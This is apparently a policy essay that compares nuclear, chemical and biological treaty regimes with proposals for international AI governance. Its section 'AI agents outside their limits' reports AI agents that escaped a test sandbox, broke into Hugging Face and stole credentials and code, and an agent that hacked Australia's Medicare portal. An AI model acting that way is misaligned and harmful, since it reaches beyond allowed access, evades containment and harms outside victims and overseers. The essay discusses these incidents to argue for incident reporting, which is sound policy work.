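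How much access is enough is also a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from the science of detecting explosions. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that would have needed inspections.

Daley's main demand is "filterability", which means that a monitoring system should separate proof of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. Designers would have to test how much information leaks when someone asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other data. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he considers it unproven that a whole system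 could withstand a hostile state.

The OPCW's record suggests that the cycle Daley describes need not prevent an agreement when the main secrets are commercial. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* records a 1997 hearing at which critics warned that foreign competitors would use inspections for industrial espionage. In 2000 the GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported that drug companies had similar fears about the later biological protocol. The OPCW has since carried out several thousand industry inspections, and no major theft of trade secrets through an inspection has become public. A company might not know it had lost a secret, but the chemical industry's continued support for the treaty suggests that companies find the risk tolerable.

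Fear of spying still reduced access. In 1998 Congress barred inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to foreign laboratories, and allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The OPCW has also never carried out a challenge inspection, so its record provides little evidence about protecting secrets at a rival's most sensitive military sites. Britain's trials were national exercises, so the hosts did not have to worry about a hostile government questioning the inspectors afterwards.

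Secrets can also leak from the inspectorate's offices. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network from a car parked next to its headquarters. After an internal assessment of the Douma attack leaked in 2019, an OPCW investigation found that two former inspectors had broken confidentiality rules. An AI inspectorate that stored training records or weights would be a far more valuable target. It should therefore leave that material at the data centre, as the OPCW does with some plant documents, and take away only the results of its checks.

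AI inspections could also find a violation too late. Daley writes that detecting a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". By the earlier estimate, 100,000 H100s could complete 10²⁶ operations in 29 days, so inspectors who read the chips' logs every three months might find the run two months after it ended. Late detection could still deter a government that feared sanctions, but it could not recall the copies. Daley therefore wants chips to report during training, with a rapid procedure for investigating suspicious results.

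More frequent reports would give a rival more data on the developer's work. A partial solution is for the monitoring device to send the same short "below the limit" message every day and give details only when a run exceeds the limit. A rival would then learn little from a year of reports on permitted work. Inspectors would still know within a day that a run had exceeded the limit, provided it used monitored chips and nobody had tampered with the device.

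## Safety standards and accident reporting

Besides its safeguards against deliberate diversion of nuclear material, the IAEA works on nuclear safety, where operators usually want to prevent accidents as much as their neighbours do. The agency has much less power over safety than over safeguards. It treats safety regulation as a national responsibility and reviews a plant's safety only at the government's invitation.

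### How voluntary standards gain force

The IAEA has published more than 200 safety standards, from general principles to detailed guides. The agency's *Safe use of nuclear technology* explains that five committees of national experts and officials cover subjects such as reactors, waste and transport. A commission then endorses the standards, and the Board of Governors approves the most important ones.

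The standards bind the IAEA's own operations and any project in which the agency assists a state, according to *IAEA Safety Standards overview* (2024). Otherwise they bind a state only if it writes them into its own law, which its regulator can then enforce. Many states have done so, and others use the standards as a benchmark. *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, describes how the regulator checked its own safety principles against them. The standards cover only peaceful facilities, not weapons plants.

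The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 added some treaty duties for states with land-based civil nuclear power plants. Each party must submit a report every three years for the others to review (ONR, 2026). The other governments send written questions, and the parties then meet in Vienna in groups that mix countries with many reactors and countries with few. Each country presents its report, answers questions and leaves with a list of problems to deal with before the next meeting. The discussions are confidential, and the only penalty for a bad review is embarrassment in front of other regulators.

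French regulator ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) counted 87 parties at the April 2026 meeting. Russia tried to report there on Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian plant that its forces occupy. The *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) objected that only Ukraine was entitled to do so. Peer review works badly when the parties disagree about which country may report on a plant.

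### Chernobyl and the duty to notify

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other country. On the morning of 28 April, instruments at the Forsmark power station in Sweden, more than 1,000 km away, picked up the fallout, and Swedish officials began asking Moscow about it. Soviet television broadcast a short announcement that evening, almost three days after the explosion.

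Five months after the Chernobyl accident, on 26 September 1986, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It needed the consent of only three states to take effect, which it did on 27 October. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) listed 133 parties, including four international organisations.

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release may cross a border and affect safety in another state. The responsible state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and every country that the release may physically affect. It must promptly add what it knows about the cause, the amount and type of material, the weather and the protective measures it is taking. These duties cover private plants as well as the government's own. Each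 party must also name a contact point that is always available.

The convention sets no deadline in hours and gives nobody the right to check a report. It covers all reactors, including those on submarines, but not nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-weapon states said in 1986 that they would voluntarily report accidents involving weapons. The biggest gap is that the state that has the accident decides whether the release could matter abroad. In autumn 2017, monitors across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium that scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident. Because the levels in Europe were harmless, Russia might have had no duty to notify other states even if it had admitted an accident.

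The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre, set up in 2005, receives these notifications around the clock. Its staff confirm each message with the sender's official contact point, pass it to other governments over a secure website and arrange help if the state asks for it. They also run exercises so that the people who receive a real message know what to do.

Countries use a separate scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, to tell the public how serious an event is. It runs from 1 to 7, with level 4 and above counting as accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one before. The country concerned assigns the rating.

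### The test at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down over the next few days. Japan met its basic duty to notify the IAEA that same day, but the information it provided was poor. It rated the accident at level 4 on 12 March, raised it to level 5 on 18 March, and moved it to level 7, the same as Chernobyl, only on 12 April. The IAEA mostly relayed what Japan told it, because members had not asked it to make its own assessment. Other governments did make their own, and on 16 March the United States advised its citizens to stay at least 80 km from the plant, while Japan had ordered people within 20 km to leave.

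In September 2011 IAEA members asked the agency to analyse future emergencies and predict their course, as well as pass on information about them. They were less willing to accept more scrutiny of their plants. The Director General, Yukiya Amano, had suggested that experts review randomly chosen reactors, but members kept such reviews voluntary. Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require upgrades at older plants. The United States and others opposed this, and in 2015 the parties settled for a declaration with no legal force.

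### Help after a chemical or biological attack

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not require states to report accidents at chemical plants. Article X covers help for a state that faces a chemical attack or the threat of one. When a state asks for help, the Director-General must open an investigation within 24 hours and normally report within another 72. The Executive Council then decides by simple majority whether to provide further aid. If there are already victims, the Director-General can send emergency help without waiting for that decision. Each member must support the system, for example by paying into a fund or declaring what equipment it could send.

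Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention requires parties to help a member endangered by a violation, but only if the UN Security Council decides that a violation has put that member in danger. A permanent member could therefore veto the finding. The treaty has no emergency centre and sets no deadlines. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations provide some of what the treaty lacks. A government has 48 hours to assess an unusual outbreak and another 24 to report it if it might be an international emergency, whether the cause is natural, accidental or deliberate. Under a rule like this, the Soviet Union could have reported the Sverdlovsk outbreak without first admitting that it had broken a treaty.

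### AI agents outside their limits

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using software tools, could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the agents without the safeguards used in its commercial products and relied on a sandbox, an isolated software environment, to contain them. The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, on 11–13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents stole credentials and downloaded source code, doing much of the work within 13 hours. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

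OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. By 26 May, an internal team had noticed that models under test had used a software flaw to reach the open internet, but the company let the evaluation continue (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*).

In the second case, an internal OpenAI agent looking up medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from documents the government released to parliament.

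| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the intrusion after reviewing old runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, see the email | 84 |
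| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, alerts Australia's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the last nine of the 92 days came after OpenAI's email reached the Australian government.

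These cases resemble accidents more than treaty violations. OpenAI did not intend the two intrusions and had nothing to gain from them. It had disabled safety systems for a test, as the operators at Chernobyl had. Disclosure also helps other operators find similar faults, as it does in nuclear power. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found breaches by its own models going back to April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

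The comparison with nuclear accidents is weaker on intent. A government could send AI agents into a rival's network and then blame a faulty sandbox, whereas no government would melt down its own reactor to attack a neighbour. An accident report could not settle whether the intrusion was deliberate. Investigators would need the developer's logs, which the developer might refuse to hand over for the same reasons that make inspection difficult.

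### The scientists' letter

On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. They consider voluntary commitments insufficient. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that they want developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. The body would keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make it public.

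Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter. He has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures. The letter partly supports this view. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes its description of some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Such failures are a reason to set containment standards, since much nuclear safety work also consists of making operators follow good engineering practice. But good practice may not be enough for stronger models. The Center for AI Safety expects that it will be years before computer security can contain AI reliably, while AI abilities advance much faster.

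Disconnecting the agent from the internet would have stopped the Medicare intrusion, but it would also have prevented the agent from doing its research. A workable standard would probably have to distinguish hacking tests, which can run on a closed network, from tasks that need a live connection and closer monitoring.

### What a duty to notify would have changed

Existing rules might not have covered either intrusion. California's frontier AI act gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. A separate category for models that deceive their developer might have applied to the Hugging Face case. Constantin reports that the EU's rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the hacking.

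OpenAI published its own disclosure framework on 16 September. The company promises to report incidents publicly within six business days if they are ready to disclose and within 12 if they need a minor investigation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. Cases that involve third parties can take longer. A duty to notify would have to put those cases first, because a victim needs a warning before the public does.

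*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers to report an incident to their government within 24 hours of discovering it. If the United States had also had a duty to pass such reports on immediately, like the one in the 1986 convention, Australia could have heard about the Medicare intrusion around 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did. A contact point open at all hours would have saved the day and a half that OpenAI's email went unread. But OpenAI took 54 days to record the intrusion, and a duty that starts at discovery would not have shortened that delay. Shortening it would also require a standard for how soon developers must check what their agents have done.

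Whether a reporting rule would have helped in the Hugging Face case depends on what counts as an incident. A rule covering any escape from a sandbox would have required a report by 27 May, more than six weeks before the attack, and a regulator could have asked why the test was still running. If the rule covered only damage to outsiders, Hugging Face would already have known about the attack by the time a report was due. Since both companies are American, a treaty limited to cross-border harm might not have applied.

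A duty to notify requires less trust than inspection because no foreign official enters a data centre. The government decides what to write in its report, which need not include model weights or training methods. The victim could in principle find in its own logs most of the useful content (which system an agent entered, when and how). The 1986 convention also lets a state supply details in confidence. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, acknowledged in September 2026 that countries do not trust one another, and chose cross-border incident reporting as one of his starting points, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

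The report could still reveal to a rival what an unreleased model can do, or describe a software flaw that nobody has repaired. A government might therefore prefer to stay silent, and it would have a better chance of avoiding detection than the Soviet Union had in 1986. Sweden detected the Chernobyl accident with its own instruments, and Hugging Face noticed its intruders before OpenAI had identified them. But the Australian government took 84 days to notice the Medicare intrusion, and did so only because OpenAI had written to it.

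## Membership, voting power and money

A duty to report accidents puts little burden on a government, but inspections and bans are much more demanding, and no state has to accept them. The three regimes offer different incentives to join.

### What each treaty offers

The NPT is an unequal bargain. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The other parties promise to do without nuclear weapons. In return, Article IV confirms their right to civilian nuclear technology and commits parties to help one another use it. Every party also promises, in Article VI, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

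Article VI has no deadline. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mainly because Washington and Moscow cut their Cold War arsenals. The last treaty limiting those arsenals, New START, expired in February 2026, and China has been building more warheads. The states without nuclear weapons once had some leverage, because the NPT initially ran for 25 years. In 1995 they let it become permanent in exchange for political promises, including a ban on nuclear tests and work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The test ban treaty has not taken effect, and the Middle East zone doesn't exist.

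Most of these states stay in the NPT anyway. A country without a bomb benefits when inspectors check its neighbours, whether or not the five recognised powers disarm.

The chemical and biological treaties ban the same weapons for every party. The United States and Russia had the largest chemical arsenals, so they had the most to destroy. Equal treatment makes both treaties easier to defend to a sceptical parliament, but it was possible only because the major powers had decided they could do without the weapons.

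All three regimes also promise technical cooperation. The IAEA has a programme for this, and the OPCW trains chemists and supports laboratories under Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW calls such help "a core operational activity" in its budget decision for 2026–2027. Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention makes a similar promise, but the treaty has no organisation to carry it out, so developing countries are still bargaining for a cooperation fund.

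### Trade with non-members

The Chemical Weapons Convention also penalises states that stay out. Members may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals with non-members, and since April 2000 the same has applied to Schedule 2 chemicals. For Schedule 3 chemicals, a member may export to a non-member only if the buyer's government certifies that the chemicals are for permitted purposes and that it will not pass them on.

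The clearest evidence that these rules influenced a decision to join comes from the United States. In 1997 the main American chemical industry association told senators that staying out could put up to $600 million of exports a year at risk, a figure the industry had estimated itself. The Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect, but senators had other reasons to vote yes, such as wanting Americans on the new organisation's council.

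The effect on other countries is harder to isolate. The treaty had 87 parties when it took effect in April 1997, about 130 when the Schedule 2 ban began, and 188 by the end of 2009. Many of the later members had small chemical industries and little trade to lose, and the OPCW was also encouraging them to join by offering training and legal help. Israel and Egypt, which both have chemical industries, stayed out despite the restrictions.

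The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting countries that operates outside the NPT, has a comparable rule. In 1992 it agreed to require comprehensive safeguards before selling reactors or fuel to any state the NPT does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state. In 2008, after American lobbying, it exempted India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT. A country with a large enough market can therefore get many of a treaty's benefits without accepting its obligations.

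| Treaty | States outside |
|---|---|
| NPT | India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. Israel has signed but not ratified |
| Biological Weapons Convention (May 2025) | Chad, Djibouti, Eritrea and Israel had not signed. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria had signed but not ratified |

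Some governments have not joined these treaties because they have more urgent problems. Those that stay out over regional security are harder to persuade. Egypt, for instance, has long refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention unless Israel joins the NPT. Trade restrictions and training courses have little effect on a government that thinks its survival is at stake.

### Who decides

| Body | Seats | Usual rule for important decisions |
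|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board of Governors | 35: 13 designated, 22 elected | Simple majority of those voting; two-thirds for the budget |
| OPCW Executive Council | 41, all elected within regions; 16 of them for states with large chemical industries | Two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes |
| OPCW Conference of the States Parties | All 193 parties | Consensus if possible; otherwise two-thirds of those voting |
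| Biological Weapons Convention meetings | All parties | Consensus |

Each year the IAEA's outgoing Board gives seats on the next Board to the member states most advanced in nuclear technology, and to the most advanced state in any region not represented among them. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, with quotas for each region. The five nuclear-weapon states hold designated seats, and so does India, because designation depends on nuclear technology and not on NPT membership. No Board member has a veto.

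The OPCW reserves its industry seats by region: five for Western countries, four for Asia, three each for Africa and Latin America, and one for Eastern Europe. Each region is supposed to fill them with the states that have its most significant chemical industries, but no seat belongs to a particular country. According to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026), 21 of the OPCW's 41 seats were up for election in November 2026. In November 2023 Russia for the first time failed to win a seat, although it had once declared the largest chemical arsenal in the world.

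A seat formula is hard to change once states have agreed on it. In 1999 IAEA members approved an amendment to enlarge the Board to 43 seats, but too few have ratified it for it to take effect.

Consensus gives every party a veto. Negotiations on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention ended in 2001 when the United States refused to accept it, and the rule has caused smaller failures since. At the convention's 2016 review conference, Iran insisted on new talks on a binding protocol, and the conference ended without the work programme that most other parties wanted. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the final document of the NPT's review conference over passages about the Zaporizhzhia power plant.

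The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about 40 governments coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods, is a case closer to AI. Wasil and colleagues note accusations that Russia has used its veto to block updates to the control lists. In 2024 the United States and several allies introduced matching national controls on quantum computers and advanced chip-making equipment instead of relying on the joint lists.

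OPCW members can adopt decisions by vote when some of them object. At the 2021 conference, according to The Trench's *OPCW*, they passed the programme and budget by 102 votes to 12, with 18 abstentions. Under a consensus rule, any one of the 12 could have blocked it. However, a government that loses a vote may refuse to cooperate afterwards or stop paying.

### Late payments

The IAEA and the OPCW both charge members according to national wealth. The OPCW uses the United Nations scale, adjusted for differences in membership. A few large economies therefore pay most of the OPCW's budget, and it runs short of money if one of them pays late.

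In November 2025 Grossi told the IAEA's Board that late payments had left the agency seriously short of cash, and the EU (2025) urged members to pay in full. By May 2026 members owed €124.2 million to the regular budget, according to the EU (2026), nearly a third of the total assessment for 2025. The EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) records that in June, with more than half of the members yet to pay, Grossi warned that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August.

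The agency was still working in September, and it had come through a similar scare before. In September 2023, when members owed over €200 million, Grossi said that within a month he might be unable to pay for salaries or lighting (World Nuclear News, *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*).

The United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the IAEA's annual budget, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, an article by two experts at the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, one of whom was chief of staff to two of the agency's heads. The only penalty for not paying is the loss of voting rights after about two years of arrears, so a large contributor can pay many months late without consequence. The article calls the delays "bullying behaviour" and warns that the agency's growing reliance on voluntary gifts could give donors too much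 say over its priorities.

The OPCW's position in late 2026 was worse. Deutsch's *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reports that on 23 November the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of the year's €83 million budget was missing. Gregory Koblentz estimated that the United States had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million contribution by October (*Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis, may pause*, The Times of Israel, 2026). If he is right, the United States owed €13.6 million, about two-thirds of the missing money. The OPCW had already spent an €8 million reserve. Dallafior said it would pause operations in December, including missions to Syria, where inspectors and the new government were preparing to destroy chemical weapons that the previous government had hidden.

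Late contributions cause problems even when members eventually pay them. The OPCW (2024) recorded a cash surplus of €6.9 million for 2022, mostly from contributions that members paid after the year had ended. The organisation had planned its work without that money. India (2025) suggested using similar late payments from 2024 to fund the full 241 industry inspections in 2027.

The Biological Weapons Convention costs far less to run than the IAEA or the OPCW, but unpaid dues have threatened even its short meetings. In 2018 the parties set up a small fund to cover shortfalls.

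An AI inspectorate would probably cost more per employee than any of these bodies. Deutsch gives the OPCW's budget as $91 million. That would pay for 91 engineers at $1 million each, a salary within the range at AI companies, and leave nothing for travel, equipment or offices. If the United States and China funded most of the inspectorate through yearly contributions, either could cripple it by withholding payment, whatever the voting rules. A levy on sales of advanced chips would be harder to withhold if manufacturers paid it directly to the inspectorate, though their home countries would have to pass laws requiring it. The founders could also require a reserve equal to a full year's budget before inspections began.

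### How a treaty reaches a company

The OPCW has no direct authority over chemical companies. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do anything the treaty bans, and to apply that law to its own citizens abroad. Each party must also set up a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) calls it "the sole official institution entitled to share information with the Secretariat". Syria's new government re-established its National Authority in October 2025, and the Director-General considered this particularly important for declaring and destroying what the old government had left behind.

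In the United States, chemical companies report to the Commerce Department, and the government combines their reports into a national declaration. When OPCW inspectors choose a plant, American officials notify the company and accompany the team. If the owner refuses entry, the government can ask a court for a warrant. The company's legal duty is to the US government, which is responsible to the OPCW.

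This arrangement depends on each country passing the necessary laws. The United States ratified the treaty in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998, and ordinary American chemical plants began filing declarations only in 2000. In recent years only about 120 of the 193 parties have reported laws that cover all the main duties.

An AI treaty could use the same route. At first it might need strict laws in only a few countries, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China, whereas chemical plants are spread across the world. But a three-year delay like the American one would matter far more for AI. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold a year, it would fall 27-fold before the first company filed a report. The parties could avoid some of this delay by making the treaty take effect only once the leading AI countries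 had passed their laws.

A developer could also avoid such a law by renting a data centre in a country without one. Its home government would therefore have to regulate what its companies do abroad, as Article VII already requires for chemical weapons.

### Certifying national regulators

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose an international body that would certify countries instead of companies. Each government would license and supervise its own developers. The body would check whether the government's rules and enforcement met an agreed minimum, and would publish its decision. Certified countries would refuse imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips. The paper suggests making both restrictions a condition of certification.

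Civil aviation works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well governments supervise their airlines but does not license airlines. The United States separately judges whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards, and airlines from a country whose regulator does not meet them cannot open new routes to the United States.

Having international auditors check national regulators, rather than frontier AI companies directly, would greatly reduce the problem of secrecy. The auditors would read laws, interview the regulator and review samples of its work, while the regulator's own staff examined training records. An American company would therefore have to show its methods to American officials but not to Chinese ones.

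The drawback is that foreign governments have to trust the regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration was among the world's most respected aviation regulators when it approved the Boeing 737 MAX, but it had delegated much of the safety work to Boeing. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. China and many other countries grounded the plane in March 2019 before the United States did. A national AI regulator could face the same pressure to protect a leading company, and further pressure from a government that wants to win the AI race. Certification would therefore work better if other members could ask for a second check when they doubted a regulator's findings.

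The trade restrictions would also be difficult to apply. A customs officer can identify a drum of a Schedule 2 chemical, but almost any product may have been partly designed with AI. Restrictions on chips would be more practical and closer to the chemical treaty's trade rules. Neither measure would do much against the United States or China, since no certifying body could easily cut off the main supplier of advanced AI or its largest rival. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could exempt a project by giving it to the army.

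### Access in return for joining

A share in the benefits of AI could give states a reason to join an agreement, as with nuclear technology. RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023) takes the IAEA's training programmes as a model for narrowing the gap between advanced and less advanced countries. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) lists wider access to AI resources among four functions of international governance. Microsoft sells such access, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

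Members could misuse the technology they receive. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. Chips carry a similar risk, because a country can use them for work it never declared. Sharing model weights is riskier still, so a supplier would do better to keep the model on its own servers, where it can cut off a member that breaks the rules.

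But the power to cut off access would worry the countries receiving it. A health service that relied on an American model would have to trust every future American president not to switch it off. Joint control might help. For example, members could place the computers in several of their countries and require a vote before anyone could suspend service. Even then, the offer would have to be better than the open-weight models that any country can already download.

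### Seats for the leaders and the complaint about two tiers

An AI body without the United States and China would leave out most frontier developers, so both would almost certainly demand permanent influence. The IAEA's rule could be adapted to give them seats without naming them. A board could designate the members with the most advanced AI, measured by training compute or the number of frontier models, and elect the rest by region. Both countries would qualify today, and others could qualify later.

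A seat on a council like the OPCW's would not satisfy a government that wanted a veto, because two of the 41 members could not stop a decision that 28 others supported. One compromise would be to let an ordinary majority order inspections but allow vetoes only on changes to the limits. If the veto also covered inspections, the two countries that most needed inspecting could always refuse them.

Any such arrangement is open to the complaint India has long made about the NPT. In 1998 the Indian politician Jaswant Singh called the nuclear order a form of "apartheid" because it let five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbade them to everyone else. Critics of an AI treaty could argue that reserved seats, limits on training and access on terms set by the leading countries would make a temporary lead permanent. American and Chinese companies would keep the models they had already trained, while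 a company in India or Brazil could never build one as capable.

Supporters can reply that a limit on training, unlike the NPT, would bind the leading countries first. A cap of 10²⁷ operations, for example, would have little effect on a country that had never used even a hundredth of that to train a model, but it would stop the largest American and Chinese developers from going further. Other countries could then catch up to the same limit. Powerful states also sometimes accept equal rules, including inspections at home, as they did under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

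This reply is convincing for a fixed cap, but less so for one that falls each year to keep pace with better algorithms. A falling cap would prevent latecomers from training models like those the leaders already had. To keep the rules equal, the leaders would have to retire any older models that exceeded the new limit or give other members access to them. The states that let the NPT become permanent in 1995 lost their best means of enforcing the promises they had received. Countries on the lower tier of an AI treaty would therefore do better to insist that it expire after a few years unless they vote to renew it.

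## What happens when a state breaks the rules

The IAEA and OPCW secretariats can inspect states that have joined the NPT or the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they cannot fine a government, confiscate its uranium or order sanctions. They report their findings to the member states, which decide whether there has been a violation and how to respond.

### From a finding to a penalty

Under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it must call on the state to correct the violation and must report the case to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. IAEA members can also cut off the agency's help to the state and suspend its membership rights. Only the Security Council can order every country to apply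 sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

Inspectors can establish that dust from an undeclared site contains processed uranium, and analysts can judge that the state's explanation does not fit the evidence. The governments on the IAEA's Board then vote on whether to call this non-compliance, and they have not always treated similar facts alike. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched about 0.2 grams of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea non-compliant. In 2005 it found Iran non-compliant. Iran's secret work was much larger and had gone on for much longer, but South Korea was also an ally of several influential Board members.

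Under Article 19 of the standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA Board can report a state to the Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify" that nobody has diverted nuclear material. The Board does not have to prove that a diversion took place, so a state cannot escape a finding by keeping inspectors out.

At the OPCW, the Executive Council first asks the state to correct the problem by a deadline. If the state fails to, the Conference of the States Parties can suspend its rights, recommend sanctions to members and, in grave cases, take the matter to the UN.

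| | IAEA | OPCW | BWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who establishes the facts | Inspectors and analysts | Inspectors and outside laboratories | Nobody, unless the UN sends investigators |
| Who decides that a state broke the rules | Board of Governors | Executive Council or Conference | Each party for itself, or the Security Council |
| What members can do without the Security Council | Stop aid, suspend membership rights | Suspend rights, recommend sanctions | Hold consultations |

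### Iran from 2002 to 2018

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. Under the rules then in force for Iran, it did not yet have to declare the Natanz plant, because the plant held no nuclear material. But when IAEA inspectors followed up, they learned that Iran had imported uranium in 1991 without reporting it and had run secret enrichment experiments.

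The Board delayed acting on this because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran over a pause in enrichment. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported the case to the Security Council in February 2006. In July the Council demanded that Iran stop enriching, and in December it imposed sanctions, more than four years after the opposition group's announcement. It imposed three more rounds of sanctions by 2010, but Iran kept adding centrifuges and had installed about 19,000 by 2013.

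Heavier American and European sanctions on oil and banking helped bring about the nuclear deal of July 2015. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep no more than 300 kg of enriched uranium and apply the Additional Protocol provisionally. In return, the UN, the United States and the European Union lifted most nuclear-related sanctions. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, arguing that the deal was too weak and too short. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, stopped applying the protocol in February 2021 and started enriching to 60 per cent two months later.

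### The finding of June 2025 and the attacks

Since 2019 the IAEA had also been asking Iran about traces of uranium at places it had never declared. In November 2024 the Board requested a comprehensive assessment, which the IAEA delivered on 31 May 2025. Much of the evidence concerned work from the early 2000s or before, and the agency had no credible indication that Iran was still running an organised weapons programme.

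On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's "many failures" to cooperate since 2019 constituted non-compliance. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records that the Board also made the separate finding under Article 19. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June. The vote gave Israel a useful justification but probably did not cause its attack, since its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations the previous November.

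The attacks also stopped the inspection of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had told the agency about the plant on the day of the vote, and inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*). They never got there, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is.

In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. Iran cancelled it on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution demanding information about the uranium. The United States and Iran then held indirect talks in Geneva, with Grossi advising on verification. On 28 February 2026, two days after a session of these talks, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency stopped its remaining verification work there.

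### Fifteen months to send a report

The IAEA's Statute requires its Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council but sets no deadline. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, acknowledges that the Board put off reporting Iran at five meetings between June 2025 and June 2026 to give it time to change course. The four governments told the Board that the agency's staff had done their job and that it was time for the Board to do the same.

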